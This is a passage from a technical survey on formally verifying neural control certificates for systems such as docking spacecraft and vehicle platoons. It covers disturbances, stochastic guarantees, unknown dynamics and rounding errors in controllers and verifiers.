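The two largest variable counts, eight and 12, need qualification. The eight-variable barrier is only a plane. The 12 variables belong to six vehicles with two variables each, and the verifier checks the conditions one vehicle at a time.

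Larger systems appear in work that relies on samples or simulations. *VertexCBF* (2026) includes a quadrotor with 13 state variables: three each for position, velocity and rotation rate, and four for orientation. The barrier has to keep the quadrotor away from a vertical cylinder. The training data consisted of a million sampled states.

*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) also tests a barrier on a quadrotor. At hover, the barrier satisfied its condition at 99.1 per cent of the states checked in a band, compared with 69.6 per cent for a barrier of another design. None of 576 simulated flights hit an obstacle when the controller used an additional safety check and a brake, which intervened in 2 to 13 per cent of steps. Without the additional check, five flights collided, by at most 6.6 centimetres. According to the paper, its results rest partly on these uncertified safeguards.

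### Filtering the certificate

The docking spacecraft of Mandal and colleagues has four state variables, which describe its position and velocity relative to the target in a plane. It has a mass of 12 kilograms, and its thrusters can exert up to 1 newton along each axis. The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second at the target and rises by about 0.002 metres per second for every metre of distance from it.

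Ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce reliably safe controllers for this task, and larger networks were not consistently better. In simulation, a controller with two layers of 32 neurons stayed within the speed limit in 5 per cent of runs, one with two layers of 64 did so in every run, and one with two layers of 200 did so in 92 per cent.

One way to verify such a controller is to chain copies of it, one per time step, into a single network. Docking took an average of at least 50 steps in these tests, so a controller with 40 neurons would become a network of 2,000 neurons, and the proof would cover only those 50 steps. Verifying a certificate requires checking only one step, which here involves 160 neurons regardless of the trajectory's length.

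Mandal and colleagues required their reach-while-avoid certificate V to decrease by ε per step, and set its thresholds at β = 1 for starting states and α = 1.00001 for unsafe states. The ordinary form of this certificate had succeeded in only one of 25 runs.

Filtering fixes the certificate's values on the goal and unsafe sets in advance. The program returns −10 for a goal state and 1.2 for an unsafe state, and evaluates the network only for other states. Since 1.2 is above α, the condition on the unsafe set holds automatically, so training no longer needs a loss term for it and the verifier no longer has to check it.

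The decrease condition also becomes easier to satisfy. Suppose V is 0.5 just outside the dock and the next step takes the spacecraft inside. An untrained network might output 1.3 there, so V would rise when it has to fall. With the filter, V drops to −10 whatever the network outputs, so this step satisfies the condition.

The verifier works with the network alone, so its query must account for the filter. For every state with V ≤ β outside the goal and unsafe sets, it must prove that the next state is outside the unsafe set and either is in the goal set or has a V at least ε lower.

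The method requires goal and unsafe sets defined by a few simple inequalities. Here the dock is a square, and the spacecraft starts in a larger square around it. The notation [−3, 3] means that both position coordinates start between −3 and 3 metres. The unsafe set includes every position more than 1 metre beyond the starting square along either axis.

With filtering, all five runs succeeded for [−2, 2], taking 1.9 hours on average. Only two of five succeeded for [−3, 3], and none did for [−4, 4] or [−5, 5] within the 12-hour limit. Filtering made the task easier, but runs still succeeded only for small regions.

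### Docking in stages

To cover larger starting regions, Mandal and colleagues trained a chain of controllers, each with its own certificate. The first controller takes the spacecraft from a small square to the dock. The second starts from a larger square but only has to reach the region that the first certificate covers, where V₀ ≤ β. A third can then target the region covered by the second certificate, and so on.

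The handover is safe because each certificate covers every state with V ≤ β outside its unsafe set, including those outside its starting square. Earlier stages treat at least as many states as unsafe as later ones do, so switching to an earlier stage never relaxes the safety requirement. A simple program selects the controller for the spacecraft's current position, runs it until the spacecraft reaches that stage's goal, then switches to the next controller inwards. Every stage takes a finite number of steps, so the spacecraft eventually docks.

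Each certificate in the chain has to decrease over only part of the spacecraft's path. The fifth, for example, has to decrease only until the spacecraft reaches the region covered by the fourth, whereas a single certificate for [−11, 11] would have to decrease all the way from the outer edge to the dock.

Mandal and colleagues include only the dock and the region covered by the latest certificate in each stage's goal, so the verifier's query does not grow with the length of the chain. Including the regions covered by all previous certificates would make the goal easier to reach, but the query would then have to include every one of those certificates.

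The chain took 20,641 seconds, or about 5.7 hours, with starting squares of [−3, 3], [−5, 5], [−7, 7], [−9, 9] and [−11, 11]. The final square has more than 13 times the area of the first. The 5.7 hours counts only the fastest of five runs at each stage. With the average time of the successful runs, the chain would take about 10.9 hours, and three of the five runs at the first stage failed. A chain that starts with [−2, 2], where every run succeeded, is more dependable and reached [−10, 10].

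Someone has to choose the stages by hand, and the choice matters. Three chains reached [−6, 6]:

| Starting squares before [−6, 6] | Time with the fastest run at each stage |
|---|---|
| [−3, 3], [−4, 4], [−5, 5] | 2.7 hours |
| [−2, 2], [−4, 4] | 3.7 hours |
| [−2, 2], [−3, 3], [−4, 4], [−5, 5] | 5.2 hours |

Adding a stage can therefore save or waste time. Mandal and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the squares and leave this to future work.

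The resulting controller also consists of up to five networks and a program that switches between them, rather than a single network, and the proof depends on the switching being correct. This is a minor drawback for a spacecraft with small networks. A more serious limitation is that composition enlarges the starting region without reducing the number of state variables. Each stage still has four, and docking in three dimensions would raise that to six.

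### Certificates for interconnected vehicles

One way to verify a system of many similar parts is to divide the proof by part. Zhou and colleagues give each vehicle or robot its own controller, barrier and Lyapunov function. The controller and barrier use the vehicle's own state and the states of a limited number of nearby vehicles, while the Lyapunov function uses only the vehicle's own state.

In the sign convention used here, the barrier of vehicle i must satisfy

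Ḃᵢ ≤ Σⱼ μᵢⱼBⱼ,

where the sum covers the vehicle and its neighbours, and μᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every neighbour j. If all vehicles start with B ≤ 0, none can be the first to cross its boundary. When Bᵢ reaches zero, every other term in the sum is at most zero, so Bᵢ cannot rise.

The Lyapunov functions satisfy a similar inequality, V̇ᵢ ≤ ΣⱼλᵢⱼVⱼ, in which the neighbours' terms allow some cooperation. Suppose two vehicles satisfy V̇₁ ≤ −V₁ + 0.6V₂ and V̇₂ ≤ −V₂ + 0.6V₁. If V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 5, the first vehicle may move away from its goal for a while, with V₁ rising at a rate of up to 2. The sum V₁ + V₂ still falls at a rate of at least 0.4 times its value, so both vehicles converge. With more vehicles, convergence requires all eigenvalues of the matrix of coefficients λᵢⱼ to have negative real parts.

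The neighbours' terms help less with safety. While all vehicles are safe, every Bⱼ is at most zero, so a positive μᵢⱼ makes the condition stricter than it would be without the neighbour's term. A positive μᵢⱼ loosens the condition only at states where a neighbour has left its safe set.

The main experiment uses a platoon, a line of vehicles following a leader. Each follower has two state variables, its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and its controller sets the acceleration. After initial training with reinforcement learning, the program trains the controllers and certificates together and uses Marabou to find counterexamples. Training and verification took an average of 37 minutes for three followers and two hours for six, but did not finish for 30 or 300.

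For longer platoons, Zhou and colleagues reuse the networks verified for three followers. The time required then stays at 37 minutes for any length, but the proof has to come from a theorem about systems with the same local structure.

As published, that theorem does not cover this case. It requires a one-to-one map from the vehicles of the new system to those of the verified system, which is impossible when the new system has 300 vehicles and the verified one has three. The theorem lets a small system inherit certificates from a larger one, but not the reverse.

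A natural fix would be to let many vehicles correspond to the same verified vehicle, provided that their neighbourhoods match. The barrier argument would still hold, because it only needs each vehicle's own inequality and non-negative coefficients for its neighbours. Convergence is harder to guarantee, because the eigenvalues depend on the whole system. Suppose every vehicle in a line has a coefficient of −1 for itself and 0.6 for each adjacent vehicle. The largest eigenvalue is about −0.15 with three vehicles, −0.03 with four and +0.04 with five, so the convergence condition fails at five vehicles even though the coefficients are the same.

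Either of two assumptions would rule this out. The first is that vehicles react only to those ahead. The eigenvalues are then the vehicles' own coefficients, which are negative however long the line is. The second is that each vehicle's own coefficient is larger in magnitude than the sum of its neighbours' coefficients. The example would meet this condition with 0.4 instead of 0.6, and a line of any length would then pass.

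The neighbourhoods also have to match. In the platoon experiments, all vehicles share their states, so a vehicle in a platoon of 300 could receive information about 299 others. Networks trained for three followers could use only a few of these, and someone would have to specify which. When robots move, a neighbour that comes within sensing range also changes the barrier's input abruptly. The published proof assumes that each barrier changes smoothly over time, so the proof would not hold if a barrier jumped from a negative to a positive value.

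The verified model uses neural networks to approximate the equations of motion, and the check adds a margin for their error. The published margin uses the largest error found on a grid of states and makes no allowance for larger errors between grid points. Even for the directly verified platoons, the result depends on the error being no larger there.

In simulation, the cooperative controller kept larger safety margins than one trained with separate certificates for each vehicle. Its average time to collision was 27.9 seconds, compared with 24.0, and its tracking error was almost the same. The original controller, trained without certificates, averaged 27.4 seconds and tracked the desired speed more closely than either. The main value of the certificates is therefore the proof they provide, since they added little measurable safety in these simulations.

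### Unions of barriers

Verification can also take a lot of computation when the safe region is complicated. Jiang and Clark cover such a region with several simple barriers instead of one complex barrier. A state belongs to the certified region if at least one barrier is at most zero at that state. The controller is a quadratic program that enforces one barrier at a time and switches between barriers.

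They propose two ways to switch between barriers, and the choice determines what the verifier has to prove. In the simpler version, each barrier must work on its own, meaning that some admissible input can always keep the state inside its set. The verifier therefore needs one check per barrier. The controller switches when the state nears the current set's boundary and is far enough inside another barrier's set. Because the threshold for entering a set is stricter than the one for leaving it, some minimum time has to pass between switches.

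In the more general version, a barrier may fail in part of its set as long as another barrier works there. The verifier must then check every combination of overlapping sets. N barriers can have up to 2ᴺ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten barriers.

| Example | Combinations to check | Each barrier alone | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three discs with little overlap | 5 | 1.12 s | 76 s |
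| Three discs with more overlap | 7 | 1.14 s | 463 s |

The extra work is sometimes necessary. A vehicle that moves forward at constant speed cannot stay inside a disc forever, so a disc alone fails as a barrier. The disc can still be useful if the vehicle can always pass from it into a neighbouring safe region. In one such example, the general conditions hold but the simpler ones do not.

For a diamond-shaped obstacle in a plane, four barriers with straight boundaries took 0.16 seconds to verify separately. A single degree-four polynomial barrier took 197 seconds and certified a smaller region.

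These barriers are all polynomials verified with sum-of-squares programs, and all of the examples have two state variables. The method also requires the input to directly affect the rate of change of every barrier. This rules out a barrier based only on position for a robot whose input is its acceleration. Jiang and Clark leave that case, which includes most of the vehicles in the neural barrier literature, to future work.

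The idea could still carry over to neural barriers, because the simpler check treats each barrier separately. Mandal and colleagues' chain of docking controllers already has a similar structure, with several certified regions and a rule for moving between them.

### Where the exponential growth goes

Each of these methods is fast only if the problem has a suitable structure. For local certificates, the work depends on the size of a neighbourhood instead of the whole system. If a vehicle needs to consider only the one ahead, each check involves four state variables, however long the platoon is. For a robot with three state variables and five neighbours, each check involves 18, far more than for any barrier in the table. Limiting the number of neighbours keeps the check small, but the controller then has to be safe without information about the others.

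For unions, the number of barriers can grow with dimension instead. Covering the outside of a box in n dimensions takes 2n flat-sided barriers, one for each face. A diamond has 2ⁿ faces, so the four barriers of the planar example become 64 in six dimensions. A chain of stages can cover a large region with few certificates if the stages' regions fit inside one another, as they do around a dock. In a maze, the number of stages could depend on the number of routes and turns.

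This is still a gain where the structure exists. Vehicles in a platoon interact mainly with those nearby, and a proof that uses this fact avoids checking combinations of distant vehicles that have no effect on each other. The risk is that the structural assumption goes unchecked. Marabou can check the inequalities for three vehicles, but it cannot check whether 300 vehicles satisfy the assumptions of a transfer theorem.

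The state of a single quadrotor is much harder to split into separate parts. The quadrotor's orientation determines the direction of its thrust, which changes its velocity and then its position, so a barrier generally has to consider all three together. The state is described by 13 numbers but has 12 independent variables, because the four orientation numbers must satisfy one equation. Even with 15 divisions per variable, as in the eight-variable Lyapunov system, a verifier would have to examine about 130 trillion boxes.

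## 2022–2026: Disturbances, randomness, unknown dynamics and numerical error

Even if a verifier could examine every box, it would prove only that the model is safe. A real quadrotor flies in wind, and its mass differs slightly from the value in the equations. Its computer updates the motors at intervals and rounds every number. The verifier also rounds numbers. Each of these gaps needs its own treatment, though a single safety margin can cover several.

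### A margin for bounded disturbances

Suppose that the true motion differs from the model by an unknown vector w of length at most d, so that ẋ = f(x, π(x)) + w. The disturbance adds ∇B · w to the Lie derivative. In the worst case, w points straight up the gradient and adds ‖∇B‖d. The boundary condition therefore becomes

∇B · f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇B‖d < 0 wherever B = 0.

In the running example with ẋ = −x and B = x² − 2.25, the gradient of B has length 3 at the boundary and Ḃ is −4.5, so the certificate holds for every d below 4.5/3 = 1.5. At the boundary, the modelled dynamics must move the state inwards faster than the disturbance can push it outwards.

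Input limits reduce the margin. With |u| ≤ 1.2 and the boundary at 1.1, the controller can move the state inwards from the boundary at a speed of at most 0.1, so d must be below 0.1. Moving the boundary in to 1, the edge of the initial set, raises the limit to 0.2. A constant outward disturbance above 0.2 drives the state outwards from x = 1 whatever the controller does.

A proof of robustness therefore always refers to a stated set of disturbances. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that no controller can withstand unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary size. In the pendulum test of *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, for instance, the disturbance combines an oscillating torque with friction. It never exceeds 0.4 newton metres within the range of speeds studied, while the motor can apply 15.

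### Training certificates to tolerate disturbances

In discrete time, a disturbance moves the next state to some point within δ of the predicted one. If the certificate V falls by ε between the current state and the predicted one, and changes by at most L per unit of distance, it still falls by at least ε − Lδ under the disturbance. V therefore keeps falling as long as δ < ε/L, so a larger ε or a smaller L allows larger disturbances.

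Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, compare three ways to train controllers and reach-while-avoid certificates for this purpose:

- Adversarial training uses a gradient search to find a next state within δ where V is high, and requires V to fall even there. The search may miss the worst state.
- The neighbourhood loss adds Lδ to the predicted next value of V, which covers the worst case at each sample.
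- Lipschitz training keeps the ordinary loss but penalises an upper bound on L when it exceeds a chosen limit. For docking, a limit of 1 worked, but training with a limit of 0.8 did not converge within 12 hours.

All three return Marabou's counterexamples to the trainer. After training, Marabou lowers the required decrease to 10⁻⁶ and searches for the largest δ at which the certificate still passes. The lower requirement leaves almost all of the decrease learned in training available to absorb disturbances.

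The table shows this certified δ, which applies to each state variable at every step. The means come from a repeat of the experiment with five runs.

| Training | Pendulum, main experiment | Pendulum, mean | Docking, main experiment | Docking, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Lipschitz | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
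| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |

The paper's headline result is a 460 per cent increase in the disturbance tolerated for the pendulum, from 0.0015 to 0.0084, but the ordinarily trained certificate in that experiment was unusually fragile. On both tasks, the mean disturbance tolerated with the best method is about 1.9 times that with ordinary training.

For docking, a δ of 0.0163 allows an error of up to 1.6 centimetres in position and 1.6 centimetres per second in velocity along each axis at every one-second step. The thrusters can change the velocity by about 8 centimetres per second in one step, so the certified velocity disturbance is about a fifth of what they can correct. The task is easier than Mandal and colleagues' version because, along each axis, the spacecraft starts at rest within one metre of the target and may move at up to 0.5 metres per second.

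The formula δ < ε/L is much more conservative than Marabou's direct check because L reflects the steepest slope anywhere. The δ it guarantees is at most 0.01 for docking and 0.0017 for the pendulum.

The formula also does not cover the certificates as built, because Wang and colleagues filter V as Mandal and colleagues did. The filtered V jumps at the edges of the goal and unsafe sets, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. A predicted state just outside the unsafe set may have a low V even though a tiny disturbance could carry the system inside. The direct check does not rely on the formula, since it tests the perturbed condition itself.

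In simulations, random disturbances of up to 0.05 caused no failures with any of the methods, but disturbances chosen to raise V did. At 0.03, controllers from ordinary training docked in 41 per cent of runs, those from adversarial training in 51 per cent and those from Lipschitz training in all of them. At 0.05, the adversarially trained controllers did worst, docking in 17 per cent of runs, so their robustness did not extend far beyond the disturbances used in training.

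These guarantees cover errors in the next state. A thrust error of 0.1 newtons fits within the docking margin, because it changes the velocity by only 0.8 centimetres per second in one step. A sensor error needs a further calculation, because the controller then responds to the wrong state. Wang and colleagues leave this case to future work.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) certifies a different property, a limit on how strongly disturbances affect a system's output relative to their own size. With a fixed pendulum controller and no training of the certificate, α,β-CROWN verified a region 51.2 times as large as a method based on matrix inequalities could. Training the certificate raised this to 67.5 times, so most of the gain came from α,β-CROWN. Training the controller as well improved the result further.

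### Random disturbances and supermartingales

Some disturbances have no useful upper bound. A very strong gust may be rare, but no controller could withstand it. If the probabilities of different gusts are known, a certificate can instead bound the probability of failure.

Such a certificate is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never higher than its present value. Its value V can still rise by chance. For example, if V is 2 now and the next step takes it to 1 with probability 0.9 and to 8 with probability 0.1, its expected next value is 1.7.

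Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, define a version for reaching a goal without entering the unsafe set. For a required probability p below 1, V must satisfy four conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. At every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is at least ε lower than V(x), for some fixed ε > 0.

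With p = 0.9, V has to climb from at most 1 to at least 10 before the system can become unsafe. Let q be the probability that V climbs this far. If each run ends when V reaches 10 or the system reaches the goal, the average final value of V is at least 10q, since V is never negative. That average cannot exceed the starting value, which is at most 1, so q is at most 0.1. The fixed decrease ε rules out runs that never end, because V would then fall below zero on average. The system therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.9.

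Reinforcement learning first gives the controller a reasonable start, and the training program then adjusts the controller and the certificate V together. The verifier checks on a grid that V decreases in expectation. To bound the expectation, it divides the possible noise into intervals, bounds V over each one and weights each bound by the probability of its interval.

To cover the states between grid points, the verifier adds a Lipschitz margin. If a state lies within τ of a grid point, the controller's output differs by at most L_π τ and the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ. Including the change in V at both the current and the next state gives a total margin of

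L_V (L_f(1 + L_π) + 1)τ.

The program computes L_V and L_π from the two networks, but the user has to supply L_f, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics.

The next table shows, in per cent, the highest probabilities that Žikelić and colleagues proved. The older method first proves that the system reaches the goal and only then deals with safety. The last two columns show results for runs that started from deliberately weak controllers, trained with 20 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 100.

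| System | Older method | New method | Weak controller, left fixed | Weak controller, trained with V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 83.4 | 93.3 | failed | 96.7 |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9 | 92.1 | failed | failed |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4 | failed | 80.9 |

The comparison of weak controllers is direct evidence that joint training helps. The program could not certify any of them when they were held fixed, but it succeeded on two of the three systems within four rounds when it could also change the controller. It failed on the pendulum either way, so joint training still needed a reasonable starting controller.

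The proved success rates are lower bounds, and the true rates may be much higher. Still, a bound of 90.4 per cent is consistent with failure in almost one run in ten.

### Why high probabilities need logarithms

A stronger guarantee is hard to verify this way because V has to be extremely steep. For p = 0.999999, V must be at least a million on the unsafe set. If an initial state lies 0.5 from an unsafe one, L_V is at least about two million, and the grid has to be correspondingly fine.

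Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of the supermartingale. The network's output then has to rise only from 0 to ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, which requires a slope of about 28. The decrease condition becomes

ln E[exp(V(x⁺))] ≤ V(x) − ε,

where E denotes the expected value over the noise. This is stricter than requiring V itself to fall on average, because the exponential gives large upward jumps more weight. In practice, the gain from the lower slope outweighs this cost.

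The logarithm also makes the grid check less conservative. A given error in V changes exp(V) by a fixed percentage, so the change is small where exp(V) is small, but a direct check has to allow for the steepest slope of exp(V) at every grid point. In an example with p = 0.9999, exp(V) is about 148 at one grid point. The direct check would require the expected next value to be below −51.6, which is impossible because exp(V) is always positive, while the logarithmic check requires it to be below 145.5. To match this, the direct check would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each direction.

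Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual bound multiplies the largest effects of successive layers, even when they belong to different neurons. Consider the network

ReLU(4a − b) + 2 · ReLU(−a + b).

The usual method bounds the effect of an input on the hidden layer by 4 + 1 = 5, then multiplies by the largest output weight, 2, to get 10. This bound is loose because the weight of 4 leads to the neuron whose output weight is 1. Weighting each hidden neuron by its effect on the output gives 4 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 6. A second refinement, which splits each ReLU into a linear part and an absolute value, lowers the bound to 4, the true value for this network.

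With both improvements and a grid refined only where necessary, they proved success probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent. This means a failure risk of at most one in a million per run, if the noise follows the assumed distribution. Their method also requires bounded noise, so a normal distribution must be truncated.

### Systems that may leave the domain

Both supermartingale methods define V on a bounded region and assume that no possible noise can take the system out of it. Cao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) that many systems have no such region. The next state may then lie where V is undefined, so the expected value of V at the next state is also undefined. One remedy is to define V outside the region too and require it to be at least 1/(1 − p) there.

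Another approach uses one function to prove that the system stays safe forever and a second to prove that it reaches the goal. The first requirement can be too strict. Under normally distributed noise, the probability of staying in a bounded safe set forever is zero, even though the system may have a good chance of reaching the goal before it leaves the set.

Cao and colleagues also examine conditions that avoid both problems. One uses a function h that is at least p on the initial set, at most 1 on the goal and at most 0 outside the safe set. At safe states outside the goal, h must satisfy h(x) ≤ λE[h(x⁺)] for some λ between 0 and 1. For a fixed λ, the valid functions form a convex set, so an optimiser can search that set directly when the dynamics are polynomial.

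On one system with two state variables, this method proved a success probability of 65 per cent with a polynomial of degree 16. The condition that also requires permanent safety could not prove even 15 per cent with degree 8. Neural certificates trained on counterexamples failed on this system and on a second one where polynomials proved 90 per cent. The networks were small and had only ten rounds of training, so these failures are weak evidence about larger networks. They show, however, that a neural certificate is not always the better choice for a small polynomial system.

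### Unknown equations and k-induction

Abate distinguishes uncertainty about the equations of motion, which more measurements can reduce, from irreducible randomness such as wind. Abate also notes that the solver step in neural proofs uses full knowledge of the model. Wooding and colleagues recover the model from data, then train a barrier with a weaker condition than usual.

The weaker condition, k-induction, lets B rise for a few steps if it comes back down by step k. For k = 2, B is at most 0 on the initial set and above some ε on the unsafe set. From any state with B ≤ 0, B may rise by at most ε in one step and must be no higher after two steps than at the start. B is then at most 0 after every even number of steps and at most ε after every odd number, so the system never enters the unsafe set. For general k, B must exceed (k − 1)ε on the unsafe set.

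For example, the system x₁⁺ = 1.2x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₁ starts within 1 of the origin and is unsafe beyond 1.2. The function B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 fails the ordinary condition, because the state (0, 1) moves to (1.2, 0), where B is 0.44. One step later the state is (0, 0.6) and B is −0.64, so B passes with k = 2 and ε = 0.44. The function x₁² + 1.44x₂² − 1.44 is an ordinary barrier, but training would have to find this particular kind of ellipse. The circle is a simpler shape, but the solver has to analyse two steps of the dynamics instead of one.

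Wooding and colleagues' barrier for a system with exponentials and sines passed verification with k = 2 but failed with k = 1. The relaxation helped that barrier, but the system may still have another barrier that passes with k = 1.

To recover the model, they write it as x⁺ = A · D(x), where D is a known list of candidate terms, such as x₁, e^(−x₁) and sin²x₁, and A contains the unknown coefficients. Each observed step gives linear equations for A. With N terms, N steps are enough if the values of D at those steps are linearly independent. In the main example, a single trajectory of length 7 determined the coefficients of six terms.

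This method needs no Lipschitz constant, because the recovered equations also hold between the data points. But the measurements must be noise-free, and the list must include every term in the true system. Suppose the true system is x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.1x³ and the list contains only x. Fitting a step from 1 to 0.6 gives x⁺ = 0.6x, which predicts that 3 moves to 1.8, but it actually moves to 4.2. Extra observations can expose such an error, but with only as many observed steps as terms, some coefficients will always fit.

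Noise would also be a serious problem in the published example. Under the stated equations, x₁ stays between about 0.48 and 0.56 during the recorded trajectory. Over this range, the terms that depend on x₁ are almost linearly dependent, so tiny measurement errors could change the coefficients greatly. Wooding and colleagues say that existing theory can extend the method to noisy data. If that theory bounds the model error, the disturbance margin can cover that error.

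Without a complete list of terms, a guarantee needs another bound on how the dynamics can vary between measurements. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Ruikun Zhou and colleagues, 2022) assumes known Lipschitz constants.

The example also violates the theory's assumption that the system never leaves its domain, the square with both variables between −2 and 2. Under the published equations, a trajectory from the initial state (1, −1.5) crosses the right edge at step 26, and the proof does not cover what happens afterwards.

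### Controllers that update at intervals

A continuous-time proof assumes that the input changes as soon as the state does. A computer reads the state, sets an input and holds it for h seconds. In the running example ẋ = x + u with u = −2x, the state goes from x₀ to (2 − e^h)x₀ by the next update, which is about −1.32x₀ when h is 1.2. A system that starts at 1 moves to −1.32, 1.74 and −2.30, so it is unsafe by the third update even though the continuous-time proof is correct.

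The disturbance margin can close this gap. If the state moves at a speed of at most M, it is at most Mh away from the last reading. The input is then wrong by at most L_π Mh. If an input error of size e changes ẋ by at most L_u e, the delay acts like a disturbance of

d = L_u L_π Mh.

In the example, L_u is 1, L_π is 2 and M is 4.5 inside the barrier. The margin of 1.5 therefore allows any h below 0.167 seconds. The exact limit is ln 3, about 1.1 seconds, so this estimate is conservative. Engineers can add to h the time needed to read sensors and compute the input.

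A discrete-time proof, by contrast, accounts for held inputs but ignores the motion between updates. One solution is to enlarge the unsafe set by the furthest distance the state can travel in one interval. For the docking spacecraft, a speed of 0.5 metres per second and a one-second step would add about half a metre along each axis, a large part of the two metres allowed.

### Rounding in the controller

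Neural networks often run in single precision, where neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Mandal and colleagues required their docking certificate to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, so a single-precision evaluation near 1 could not reliably confirm the decrease.

The spacecraft runs only the controller, so the exact V must still decrease under the rounded controller. A thrust error of 10⁻⁶ newtons changes the velocity by about 8 × 10⁻⁸ metres per second in one step. If V changes by 10 per unit of velocity, this error shifts V by 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is eight times the 10⁻⁷ decrease that the proof guarantees, although the actual decrease may be far larger at most states. The disturbances that Wang and colleagues certified for docking are about 200,000 times larger than this velocity error. A robust certificate can therefore cover ordinary rounding in the controller with almost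 no extra work.

### Rounding in the checker

Rounding in the verifier is more dangerous, because it can produce a false proof. The tolerance δ in dReal at worst causes it to reject a valid certificate, but ordinary rounding can also cause a verifier to accept an invalid one. Interval arithmetic can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but fast bound propagation on a GPU normally rounds to the nearest number. A quantity with a computed upper bound of −10⁻⁹ might then actually be positive.

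Requiring a bound of −0.0001 instead of 0 protects against small rounding errors, but large weights can make the errors much bigger. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. The order of additions can therefore determine whether part of a network has any effect.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard used floating-point error to find inputs that fooled image classifiers at points where a complete verifier had declared them robust. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues deliberately built classifiers with hidden behaviour that the verifier missed because of rounding. Training against a verifier's bounds could in principle also favour networks that pass because of its errors, since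 training rewards whatever the verifier accepts.

A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For linear constraints, Farkas' lemma gives such a proof as a list of weights that combine the constraints into a contradiction. The checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do exactly with fractions. Isac and colleagues added proofs of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). For bound propagation, the proof could list every box and its bounds, but at 100 bytes per box, the 2.7 billion boxes for the eight-variable Lyapunov system would take up 270 gigabytes.

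*LLM2Cert* uses Lean to check certificates, but only those that are short formulas. It cites *TorchLean*, a project to formalise neural networks in Lean, which could help extend these checks to trained networks.

Even a proof about real numbers describes a slightly different controller from the one the machine runs. Closing this last gap requires a proven limit on the deployed code's rounding error that accounts for the order in which the code adds numbers. This limit should be tiny for a small controller with moderate weights. Engineers can then add its effect on the motion to d, along with the wind, the model error and the update delay, and check the barrier once against the total.
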